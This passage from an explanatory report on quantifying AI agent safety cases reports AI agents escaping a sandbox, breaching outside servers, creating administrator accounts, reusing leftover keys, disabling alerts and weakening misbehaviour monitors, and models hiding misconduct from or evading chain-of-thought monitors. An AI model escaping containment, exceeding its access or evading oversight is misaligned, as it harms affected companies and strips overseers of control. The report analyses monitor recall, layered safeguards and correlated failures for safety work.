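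OpenAI ran this system on the recorded behaviour from July, and the system raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The monitor also caught a live incident on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a gap in its network isolation. It flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same article describes a "Control Room" that can, within 35 seconds, stop research models from producing further output.

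Those 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they are only the last part of the response.

| Step | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Escape to alert | about 30 minutes | Replay of the July incident |
| Escape to alert | up to 15 minutes | Live incident in September |
| Alert to start of human review | 3 minutes | Live incident in September |
| Start of review to decision | up to 30 minutes | Target set in August |
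| Order to halt | up to 35 seconds | Control Room, described in November |

With the slower of the two detection times, the total from escape to halt is about 64 minutes. This is only a rough estimate because it adds times from a simulation, a real incident and a target. But 30 hours is 28 times as long, and a response several times slower than this estimate would still have come before the breach of Hugging Face.

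Before breaching Hugging Face, the agents entered a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI's timeline shows them running code there at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, about 44 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed internal data. OpenAI believes that the replayed alert would have given its staff time to act before the agents entered any outside service. The published figure does not confirm this, because an alert "more than 30 hours" before the Hugging Face breach could have come before or after the agents entered the Modal customer's system.

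Many failures also do damage much faster. When the agents attacked Hugging Face directly, its servers disclosed internal data three minutes after receiving a malicious file. A coding agent can delete a database in seconds. The chance that a response comes too late (s in the coding agent's formula) therefore depends on how the times to harm are distributed. Suppose 20% of an agent's hazardous actions cause harm after 10 seconds, 30% after 45 minutes and 50% after 10 hours.

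| Response | Time from action to halt | Share of detected actions stopped too late, s |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | 64 minutes | 50% |
| A person decides, and the stop itself is instant | 63 minutes | 50% |
| The alert pauses the agent automatically | 31 minutes | 20% |
| A check blocks the action before it runs | none | 0% |

Making the 35-second stop faster would not prevent any of the late responses, while removing the wait for a human decision would prevent three-fifths of them. Only a check before the action is quick enough to stop the fastest harms. In OpenAI's Codex, another model can review commands that need elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested from the July incident. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI concludes that safeguards must "operate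 at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

Stopping a model's output also does not undo what its agents have done. In July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents. On 19 July, agents from a different model had found access keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control. A timed drill should therefore end when staff have revoked every credential and removed every agent-created account, which takes much longer than 35 seconds.

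These times come from OpenAI's own research environment, which is their most important limit for deployed systems. The company has adapted the monitor for some external uses of its most capable models, but it does not routinely send flagged cases from those uses to its human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation for the user to review. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. A safety case for a customer's agent would therefore need that customer's response times.

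### How much two detections prove

Suppose that a tester stages n varied failures and the monitor catches all of them. By the same reasoning as for trials without a failure, the 95% lower bound on its recall, r, is

r = 0.05^(1/n)

| Staged failures, all caught | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

If the monitor misses one failure, the tester needs 93 cases instead of 59 to support a recall of 95%.

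The July replay and the September escape are two detections without a miss, which would give a lower bound of 22% on the detection rate if they were random trials, but they were not. When OpenAI expanded the monitor, it already knew in detail what the agents had done in July, and its technical report says that hindsight had improved its ability to find such behaviour. The replay is therefore similar to rerunning a program on the input that once crashed it. It is worth doing, and a failure would have been alarming, but success is only weak evidence that the monitor would detect new kinds of incident. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

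The September escape is better evidence because the behaviour was new and the run was live. But OpenAI could report it promptly only because the monitor caught it. Any other escapes the monitor missed that month would not appear in the count, so the true number of trials is unknown.

Counting each agent in the July attack as a trial would also be wrong. Seven hundred detections without a miss would give a lower bound of 99.6%, but those agents shared a message board and copied one another's methods. The size of the group also makes the incident easier to detect. A monitor that flagged only 1% of misbehaving agents, independently of one another, would miss a single agent 99% of the time but would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of 700. The replayed alert came early, when probably only a few agents were out, so the group's size weakens the result but does not invalidate it.

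OpenAI may have a source of better trials in its continuous tests, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. If these teams succeeded in 299 sufficiently different ways and the monitor flagged every success, the company could claim a recall of 99% for failures of that kind. The people who design the monitor should not see the attempts beforehand. The monitor would also have to be in its normal state during each attempt, which a developer cannot assume. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had disabled alerts during internal coding tasks.

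A model may also act differently in staged cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the company had expected. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in use, so the tests could rank models even though they got the rates wrong. A correct ranking is not enough for a bound on recall, which has to hold for the failures that occur in use.

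OpenAI can use real traffic to estimate how many hazardous cases the monitor's initial classifiers miss, because the second model reviews a random 5% of the activity they clear. If the second model finds x hazardous cases in this sample, the classifiers probably missed about 20x in total. If the second model recognises every hazardous case it sees, the chance that it finds none is 0.95^m when the classifiers have missed m. This chance drops below 5% at m = 59, so a sample with no hazardous cases still leaves up to 58 missed cases plausible, however much traffic the company has screened. The sample does not cover frontier training runs or internal coding agents, because their activity skips the classifiers and goes straight to the second model.

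### The load of false alarms

A monitor with high recall is easy to build if false alarms don't matter, since it can flag everything. Suppose a company monitors 10 million transcripts in a month, 100 of which contain a hazardous action. If its monitor catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, or about 10,000, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are real.

If a person needs ten minutes for each alert, the month's alerts take almost 1,700 hours to review, or about ten months of full-time work. With 14 alerts arriving each hour, the company needs at least two or three people on duty day and night. Under a rule like OpenAI's August target, staff must pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. If they missed that deadline for 5% of the false alarms, they would interrupt harmless work 500 times a month.

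False alerts also harm reviewers' judgement, though less visibly. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff looked at a genuine warning and let the run continue. When 99% of alerts are false, letting the run continue is nearly always the right decision, and reviewers will learn to make it quickly.

Several stages of review can reduce the load considerably. Suppose the investigating agent clears 99% of the false alarms it receives, a final check clears 90% of the rest, and each stage passes on 95% of the real cases.

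| Stage | False alarms left | Real cases left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| Investigating agent | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| Final check | 10 | 86 | 90% |

Staff now receive about 96 alerts a month instead of more than 10,000, and most of them are real. But each stage also discards some real cases, so overall recall has dropped from 95% to 86% and missed cases have risen from 5 to 14. A safety case must use the recall of the whole chain, up to the point where a person or an automated system stops the agent, because testing only the first monitor would overstate recall. With so few false alarms, the company could let every alert pause the agent automatically, although the pause would come only after all three stages had finished.

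The false-positive rate is much easier to measure than recall, because a day of ordinary traffic provides hundreds of thousands of transcripts, almost all of them harmless. Real escapes are so rare that OpenAI has to stage simulated ones to measure recall.

### Whether the model's reasoning can still be monitored

Several of OpenAI's monitors read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes out its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. The company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and some of its tests measure how well a model can evade a monitor that reads its reasoning.

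OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi expects that monitoring reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, but accepts that monitors which see both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape for now.

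A recall estimate therefore applies only to the model it was measured on, as a failure bound does. If a monitor catches 95% of one model's hazardous actions and 90% of its successor's, the share it misses doubles even though the monitor is the same. The 59 staged failures that support a claim of 95% recall have to be repeated for every new model. The July replay used records from older models, so it is not evidence of how well the monitor would read Astra's reasoning.

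OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their tasks without mentioning it in their reasoning. Lowering a model's reward whenever a monitor flags its reasoning might teach the model to hide misconduct rather than stop it. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and its September guidelines advise against showing the reasoning to automated graders.

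OpenAI accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning (RL). Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would have raised about deploying those models. It also put the chance that the mistake had taught them to leave out signs of concerning goals, such as seeking power, at roughly 3%. Both numbers are the reviewer's personal estimates, not measurements, but they address a possibility that a count of caught failures would miss, because a monitor may find nothing wrong with a model that has learned to omit the signs it checks for.

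In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed making monitorability a condition for building more capable systems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a plan in which companies would agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses one. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

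The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. An outside assessor could test monitorability more directly by staging failures the developer has never seen and counting how many the developer's monitor catches. The developer would have to give the assessor access to both the model and the monitor.

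## Combining tests of parts into a bound for the whole

When a safety case claims a very low failure probability, testing the whole deployment takes too many trials. A developer can avoid most of them by testing the parts and multiplying the results. Suppose an agent has to get past four obstacles before it can do serious harm. Thirty failed tries at an obstacle show that the agent gets past it at most about one time in ten, and multiplying the four figures gives a bound of 1 in 10,000. Testing the whole task would take 30,000 tries to show the same bound, instead of 120.

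Multiplying the probabilities that an agent gets past each obstacle is valid only if each probability still holds once the agent has got past the other obstacles. This applies whether the obstacles are steps of a dangerous task, all of which the agent must complete, or safeguards, all of which must fail. Separate tests of the parts usually provide no evidence that this condition is met.

### Testing a dangerous task one step at a time

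Phuong and colleagues (2024) devised a way to test agents on dangerous tasks that they almost never complete. They divided each task into milestones and ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much we can infer from such a record about a campaign of many attempts. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Let k be the number of milestones, p the chance of passing a single milestone in one attempt, and B the number of attempts, where each try at a single milestone counts as one.

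If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Such a run can end at B − k + 1 different points in the campaign, and each has probability p^k, so

risk ≤ (B − k + 1) · p^k, or about B · p^k

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are C(B, k) ways to place them, so

risk ≤ C(B, k) · p^k, or about (B · p)^k / k!

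The approximations hold when p is small, B is much larger than k, and the risk is small. With four milestones, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the risk is about 1 in 10 billion if failures reset progress and 4 in a million if they don't. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if failures reset progress and multiplies it by 16 if they don't.

### What forty failed tests cover

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the Gemini record. Both models are long out of date, so the result illustrates the method and isn't evidence about current agents. The researchers asked how many attempts could be allowed, given the forty failed runs, with 97.5% confidence that the risk of completing the task stays below 1%.

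1. The record rules out any set of success rates under which forty failures in a row would have had less than a 2.5% chance.
2. Among the sets that remain, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when the four rates are equal. Solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.025 gives p = 8.8%.
3. The chance of an uninterrupted pass is then 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600.
4. If failures reset progress, the risk is at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.
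5. If the agent keeps its progress, the risk is the chance of at least four successes in B attempts. This is 0.8% for 10 attempts and 1.2% for 11, so the record covers only 10.

An agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time and keeps its progress after a failure would complete the task within 169 attempts with a probability of more than 99.9%. The same forty failures are therefore consistent with either a risk of at most 1% or near-certain success, depending on whether a failure erases the agent's progress.

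Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also varied the number of milestones and tests.

| Milestones | Failed tests per milestone | Attempts covered if failures reset progress | Attempts covered if the agent keeps progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

With four milestones, doubling the tests multiplies the covered attempts by 11 to 15 if progress resets between attempts, but at most doubles them if the agent keeps its progress. To cover a million attempts with a risk of at most 0.01%, a tester needs about 1,200 failed tests with resets and 16 million without. If the agent saves its progress after every second milestone, the formula for large numbers of attempts gives about 31,000. If only some milestones are hard to get through in a million attempts, the tester should divide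 the tests equally among those and run almost none on the rest.

Most software agents keep much of their progress after a failed attempt, because files, accounts and stolen credentials remain. In July 2026, for example, agents at OpenAI reused leftover access keys. A developer can impose a reset by destroying the sandbox and revoking every credential after each failure. In the four-milestone example, the same test record would then cover 169 attempts instead of 10, if the developer can show that nothing survives the reset.

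### The cap must hold after every history

The calculation needs three conditions to hold in deployment:

- The agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, and no progress survives where the calculation says a failure erases it.
- Every attempt counts towards B.
- After every possible history, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is no higher than the success rate in the tests.

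The third condition is the hardest to meet because a low average success rate is not enough to satisfy it. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns a user gives the agent a hint that gets it past any milestone, and that without the hint it always fails. If two milestones are each tested in a fresh campaign, the agent will pass each test 5% of the time. Its chance of passing both in two attempts within one campaign is also 5%, because an agent that passes the first must have the hint, which also gets it past the second. Multiplying the two test success rates would put that chance at only 0.25%.

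Learning between attempts also violates the condition. An agent that keeps notes may do better on its twentieth try than it did from a fresh start. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task. The milestone tests do not check this condition, which is a strict form of the transport assumption. Testers could check it by starting some runs from states the agent reached by itself, with its memory of earlier failures intact.

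Without the condition, testing the parts separately loses almost all of its benefit. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) for systems that fail only when every component fails. If the failures may depend on one another in any way, tests of the components give no tighter a bound than the same number of tests of the whole system. Forty failed tests would then bound the chance of an uninterrupted pass at 9.2%, instead of 1 in 16,600.

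This gives developers a questionable incentive to divide tasks into more milestones. Using six milestones instead of four, with ten failed tests each, adds only twenty tests but raises the number of covered attempts under reset from 169 to more than 222,000. The improvement is real if each new milestone is a separate difficulty, but not if one hint or new skill gets the agent past three of them at once.

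### Three layers of safeguards

An agent that must get past a permission check, a monitor and a sandbox is much like one that must pass three milestones. If each safeguard fails on 1% of hazardous actions and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this product rule and objects that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth".

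*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine layers without assuming independence. Each layer checks something different, and the system is safe only if all three hold, so the layers are not backups for one another. The user layer checks a plan against the user's intent and permissions before the agent observes anything. The operational layer checks whether the agent is in conditions it has been certified for, and the functional layer supervises each movement or action as it happens. For a coding agent, the layers might check that the user is allowed to order a database migration, that the agent is connected to the test database, and that each command stays within set limits.

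Each layer has a contract that states the probability that its guarantee holds if its assumption holds. That guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. In an example with a care-home robot, Bensalem and colleagues set them to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 and apply four formulas.

| Probability that the system is safe | What the developer has to measure | Value in the example |
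|---|---|---|
| At least p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 | Each layer separately | 0.770 |
| p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + P(U and O fail) + P(U and F fail) + P(O and F fail) | Also how often each pair fails together | 0.830 |
| 1 − P(at least one layer fails) | Also how often all three fail together | 0.826 |
| p_U × P(O holds, given U) × P(F holds, given U and O) | Each layer on the cases where the earlier ones held | 0.857 |

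The top formula is the safest to use because it is a lower bound that holds however the failures are related. The pairwise formula is an upper bound, although Bensalem and colleagues present it as a lower bound. It leaves out the final correction, the probability that all three layers fail together, so it overstates safety by that amount (0.004 in the example). The bottom two formulas are exact and should agree, but they give different values here because the illustrative inputs do not describe a single consistent system.

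The bottom formula is the most useful guide to testing because each factor is conditional on the earlier layers, as the milestone calculation requires. Bensalem and colleagues concede that nobody can yet estimate these factors rigorously for language-model agents, since the steps within a run depend on each other and several layers may use the same model.

Shared failures have opposite effects in the two arrangements. The table applies to three layers that each fail 1% of the time.

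| How the failures are related | All three fail (backups) | At least one fails (all needed) |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 | 3% |
| They are independent | 1 in a million | 2.97% |
| A tenth of each layer's failures share one cause | about 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% |
| They always coincide | 1 in 100 | 1% |

If a system has three layers that each fail 1% of the time and all must hold, the developer can ignore dependence between failures and lose little, because the total failure probability is at most 3% in any case. Most claims of very low risk from layered safeguards are instead about backups, where one working layer is enough. The total failure probability is then 10,000 times higher if the failures are fully dependent than if they are independent.

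### One cause that defeats several safeguards

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, represents a common-cause failure as a separate term. If q_cc is the probability that one cause defeats both of two barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure probabilities when that cause is absent, then

P(both fail) = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) · q₁ · q₂

With three layers, the last term is a product of three probabilities. If each layer fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures share one cause, q_cc is 0.001 and the other failure probabilities are about 0.009. The joint failure probability is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³, or 0.0010007. The shared cause accounts for more than 99.9% of it. Adding a fourth layer vulnerable to the same cause, or making each layer's other failures ten times rarer, would barely reduce the joint failure probability.

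Reliability engineers call the shared fraction, here 0.1, the beta factor. It would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to bring the joint probability down to about one in a million. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence, a developer has to collect 30,000 failures of one layer and find that at least one of the other layers worked every time. If the layer fails on 1% of hazardous actions, this takes 3 million staged actions. Testing all three layers together for a joint failure probability of one in a million takes the same number, so a developer that has to demonstrate independence by testing doesn't reduce the number of staged actions it needs.

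The developer also cannot assume that the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, found the subjective arguments for independence too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom. Without evidence of independence, a developer can claim only that the layers together fail no more often than the most reliable layer does alone. In this example, that bound is 1%, which 300 tests of one layer would support.

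A common cause of failure can be non-technical. In OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, the common cause was misplaced trust in the sandbox, which had also led the company to do without routine monitoring. Multiplying the sandbox's failure probability by the monitor's would have left out this shared cause.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each output. If the versions failed independently, two of three would rarely be wrong at once. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

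Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

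Of the 27 programs, six never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and all were correct on more than 99%. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of this happening even once in a million tests would have been less than 1 in 4,000, even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" (quoted on Ganssle's embedded systems blog).

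The result applies to one problem, and most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complained that some of these critics had misdescribed it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Hatton's partial replication with a different benchmark also failed to find independence. Hatton later argued that several versions can still be worth having.

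Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in 10,000. The actual rate is 2% × ½ × ½, or 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high. A flaw in the specification has an even stronger effect, since every programmer who follows it makes the same mistake.

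*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which had not yet passed peer review, found a similar pattern in coding agents. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five agents, running 23 different models, write 48 versions of the same missile program in three languages. Diversity helped, but the versions still had substantial common-mode failure and were far from independent.

### Language models that check language models

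Developers increasingly use one model to check another, as OpenAI does in its monitoring. The best evidence on how such checks combine comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested gates that approve or block an agent's actions before they run. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which the gates should have blocked.

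| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The judge missed about 9% of the actions that got past the text patterns, roughly its usual rate, but a judge missed about half of the actions that got past the other judge. The text patterns complemented a judge better than a second judge did, even though they were less accurate than either judge. Adding more patterns for cloud systems cut the text-pattern gate's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges would have missed. A developer should therefore choose a second monitor by testing it on the first one's failures, not by comparing overall recall.

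The near-independence of the patterns' failures from the judges' is limited evidence for a safety case. Seven joint misses in 560 give a 95% interval from 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be almost twice the rate predicted by independence. The patterns had also been tuned on some of the test actions and patched after others. They missed 53% of actions from an outside source, and on those actions their failures were about midway between independence and full overlap with the judges' failures. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the gates, and an attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them.

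The table counts a case as caught if a gate refers it to a human reviewer. When Yang counted these cases as misses instead, five conclusions reversed. A company whose reviewers approve most alerts under time pressure should probably count referred cases as misses.

Larger panels of judges do not solve the problem. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry as much information as

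n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent votes. This can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes and no panel of similar judges could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. The 32 judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) were worth about two votes.

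Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the family, the prompt or the training seed did not remove shared errors, and that ten judges provided as much evidence as 2.89 independent votes on a safety dataset. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model.

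Some of this correlation may come from the test items. If people disagree about the right answer, or the label is wrong, good judges will all be marked wrong on the same items. This probably inflates the figures for language inference, where people often disagree. It is a weaker explanation for Yang's results, because a human annotator had independently confirmed every label in the outside set.

The checker can also make the same errors as the model it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), LLM judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. If a coding agent deletes a branch after misreading an instruction, a monitor built on a similar model may misread it the same way and not flag the deletion. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies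 the same reasoning to alignment training. It favours using several techniques rather than one because none is reliable enough alone, but adding techniques helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

### Replacing samples with proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to avoid these sampling problems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may show that a certain harm is impossible or that its probability is below some number.

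Unlike tests, a proof covers every input that the model allows, including those nobody would think to sample and those an attacker would search for. A proof that covers the whole system also removes the need to assume independence. However, no one is close to producing such a proof for a large language model itself, even for its answers to a single prompt.

Researchers have therefore proved properties of the software around the model. Bensalem and colleagues describe two examples, VeriGuard and Agent-C. VeriGuard generates a policy for an agent, formally verifies it in advance and enforces it with a light monitor while the agent runs. This reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. Agent-C translates rules about the order of actions into logic and uses an automated solver to keep the agent's output within them. On retail and airline benchmarks, the agent followed the rules in every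 case. For robots, a control barrier function corrects each movement just enough to keep the robot within a safe region, if the model of the robot's dynamics is accurate.

These results come from benchmarks and experiments and are much narrower than the 2024 proposal. VeriGuard and Agent-C deal with whether an agent follows a policy, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that neither checks whether the agent's surroundings match the policy's assumptions. None of these methods gives a failure bound for everything a commercial agent does over a deployment.

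In the milestone calculation, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer-assisted proof to extend the record's coverage from 169 attempts to 185, assuming that the agent loses its progress after a failure (reset). The computer divided the possible success rates into about 1.28 million regions and bounded the risk in each, and a separate program rechecked every region. The proof does not test the reset assumption, and if the agent actually keeps its progress, the coverage falls to 10 attempts.

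### Specifying harm and modelling the world

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an agreed list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. A proof can establish that a system meets its specification without showing that either one meets those needs.

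The rule "never delete a branch without the owner's approval" is precise enough that one can prove a coding agent obeys it. But it forbids some harmless clean-up and lets the agent overwrite the branch's contents. The company actually wants the agent never to destroy work that someone wants to keep, and nobody knows how to write that as a formula over commands and files. Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem. ShieldAgent, which extracts such rules from policy documents, reached a rule recall of 90.1%, and a proof that the agent obeys every listed rule gives no protection where the relevant rule is missing.

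The world model can be wrong in the same way. A proof that OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet in July 2026 would have been correct, but it would have been useful only if its world model had included the shared service through which they reached the internet, and that service's flaws. The requirements for the Boeing 737 MAX's software had a similar gap.

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach at least requires a developer to write down its assumptions, so reviewers can challenge them. Test results also depend on assumptions about the world, but these often remain implicit in the choice of test cases. However, a proof can look conclusive, and a reviewer impressed by the mathematics may spend less effort on the assumptions.

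A partial proof can also make a system more likely to pass its test without shortening the test. With its monitor and recovery procedure, the coding-agent company needed about 430 million clean test tasks for a full release. Suppose it proves that the permission system blocks every command that would delete a production database. It can then ignore that hazard, but it still has to show that the combined rate of all the remaining hazardous actions is below the same limit, which takes the same 430 million tasks.

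Simple, provable checks are more valuable when paired with a monitor that uses a language model. A permission rule doesn't use the agent's explanation as an input, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation cannot change its result. Sizewell B's hard-wired secondary system played the same role alongside a complicated program. The developer should still measure how often the rules and the monitor fail together, by collecting the monitor's misses and counting how many the rules would have stopped.

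## Putting a probability on the argument itself

A failure bound depends on an argument that may be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify this doubt in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They used an inability argument, from a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues, that a model cannot meaningfully help with cyberattacks. Nobody could make this argument for the strongest models of late 2026, because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' servers that July. But every safety case still raises the question of how far to trust its argument.

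Barrett and colleagues compare putting a probability on an argument with judging a weather forecaster. If one in 20 of her past predictions of sunshine was wrong, a listener can be 95% confident the next time she predicts sunshine. That 95% comes from her record and is separate from the prediction itself, which might also be a probability.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed the Assurance 2.0 method from their experience with critical systems. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) treats a safety argument as an approximation, in ordinary language, to a deductively valid proof. The author first builds a positive case, in which the premises of each step must together guarantee its conclusion. Critics then look for defeaters, and the author has to refute each one or change the system or the argument. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough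 to accept.

The goal is an indefeasible argument, one so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision. Assessors assign probabilities only after the argument meets this standard.

One part of the cyber argument, which Barrett and colleagues expanded for illustration, concerns new types of attack that a model might make possible. The claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect such an attack and take the model offline. It has three premises:

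- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

One, five and one add up to seven only if the developer takes these steps one after another without a pause. Assurance 2.0 requires the author to state this condition as a side-claim so that reviewers can challenge it.

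Barrett and colleagues raise two defeaters. New types of cyberattack have gone undetected for many weeks, so detection within one day looks optimistic. Executives under pressure to keep the model online may also ignore the shutdown protocol, even if it worked in a drill. Until a defeater is resolved, the premise it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that premise.

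The template relies on monitoring because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, but monitoring may miss those attacks for the same reason. This doubt about detection is especially hard to accept as a residual risk, because experts would have to estimate the harm from attacks they cannot describe.

The method also requires assessors to ask how much each piece of evidence adds to what they already believed. Suppose they are 80% sure that monitoring is fast enough, and the monitoring then passes a trial. If fast monitoring would pass 95% of the time and slow monitoring 50% of the time, the pass raises their confidence to 88%. If the figures were 99% and 95%, the pass would raise it only to 81%, because slow monitoring would pass almost as often as fast monitoring.

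### From the premises to the top claim

Assessors assign a probability to each premise and side-claim at the bottom of the argument, then combine these upwards. Suppose a claim needs five premises, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

Assessors who cannot justify independence can add up the doubts instead. Each premise has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is no more than 25%:

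P(all five are true) ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

This lower bound holds however the premises are related. It is exact only when no two premises can be false at once, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as exact when the doubts are independent. At the other extreme, if the premises are always true or false together, the probability is 95%.

Confidence drops quickly as the argument grows.

| Premises | All true, if each is 95% likely and independent | All true, at least, in any case | Probability each premise needs for 95% overall, in any case |
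|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 99% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 99.75% |
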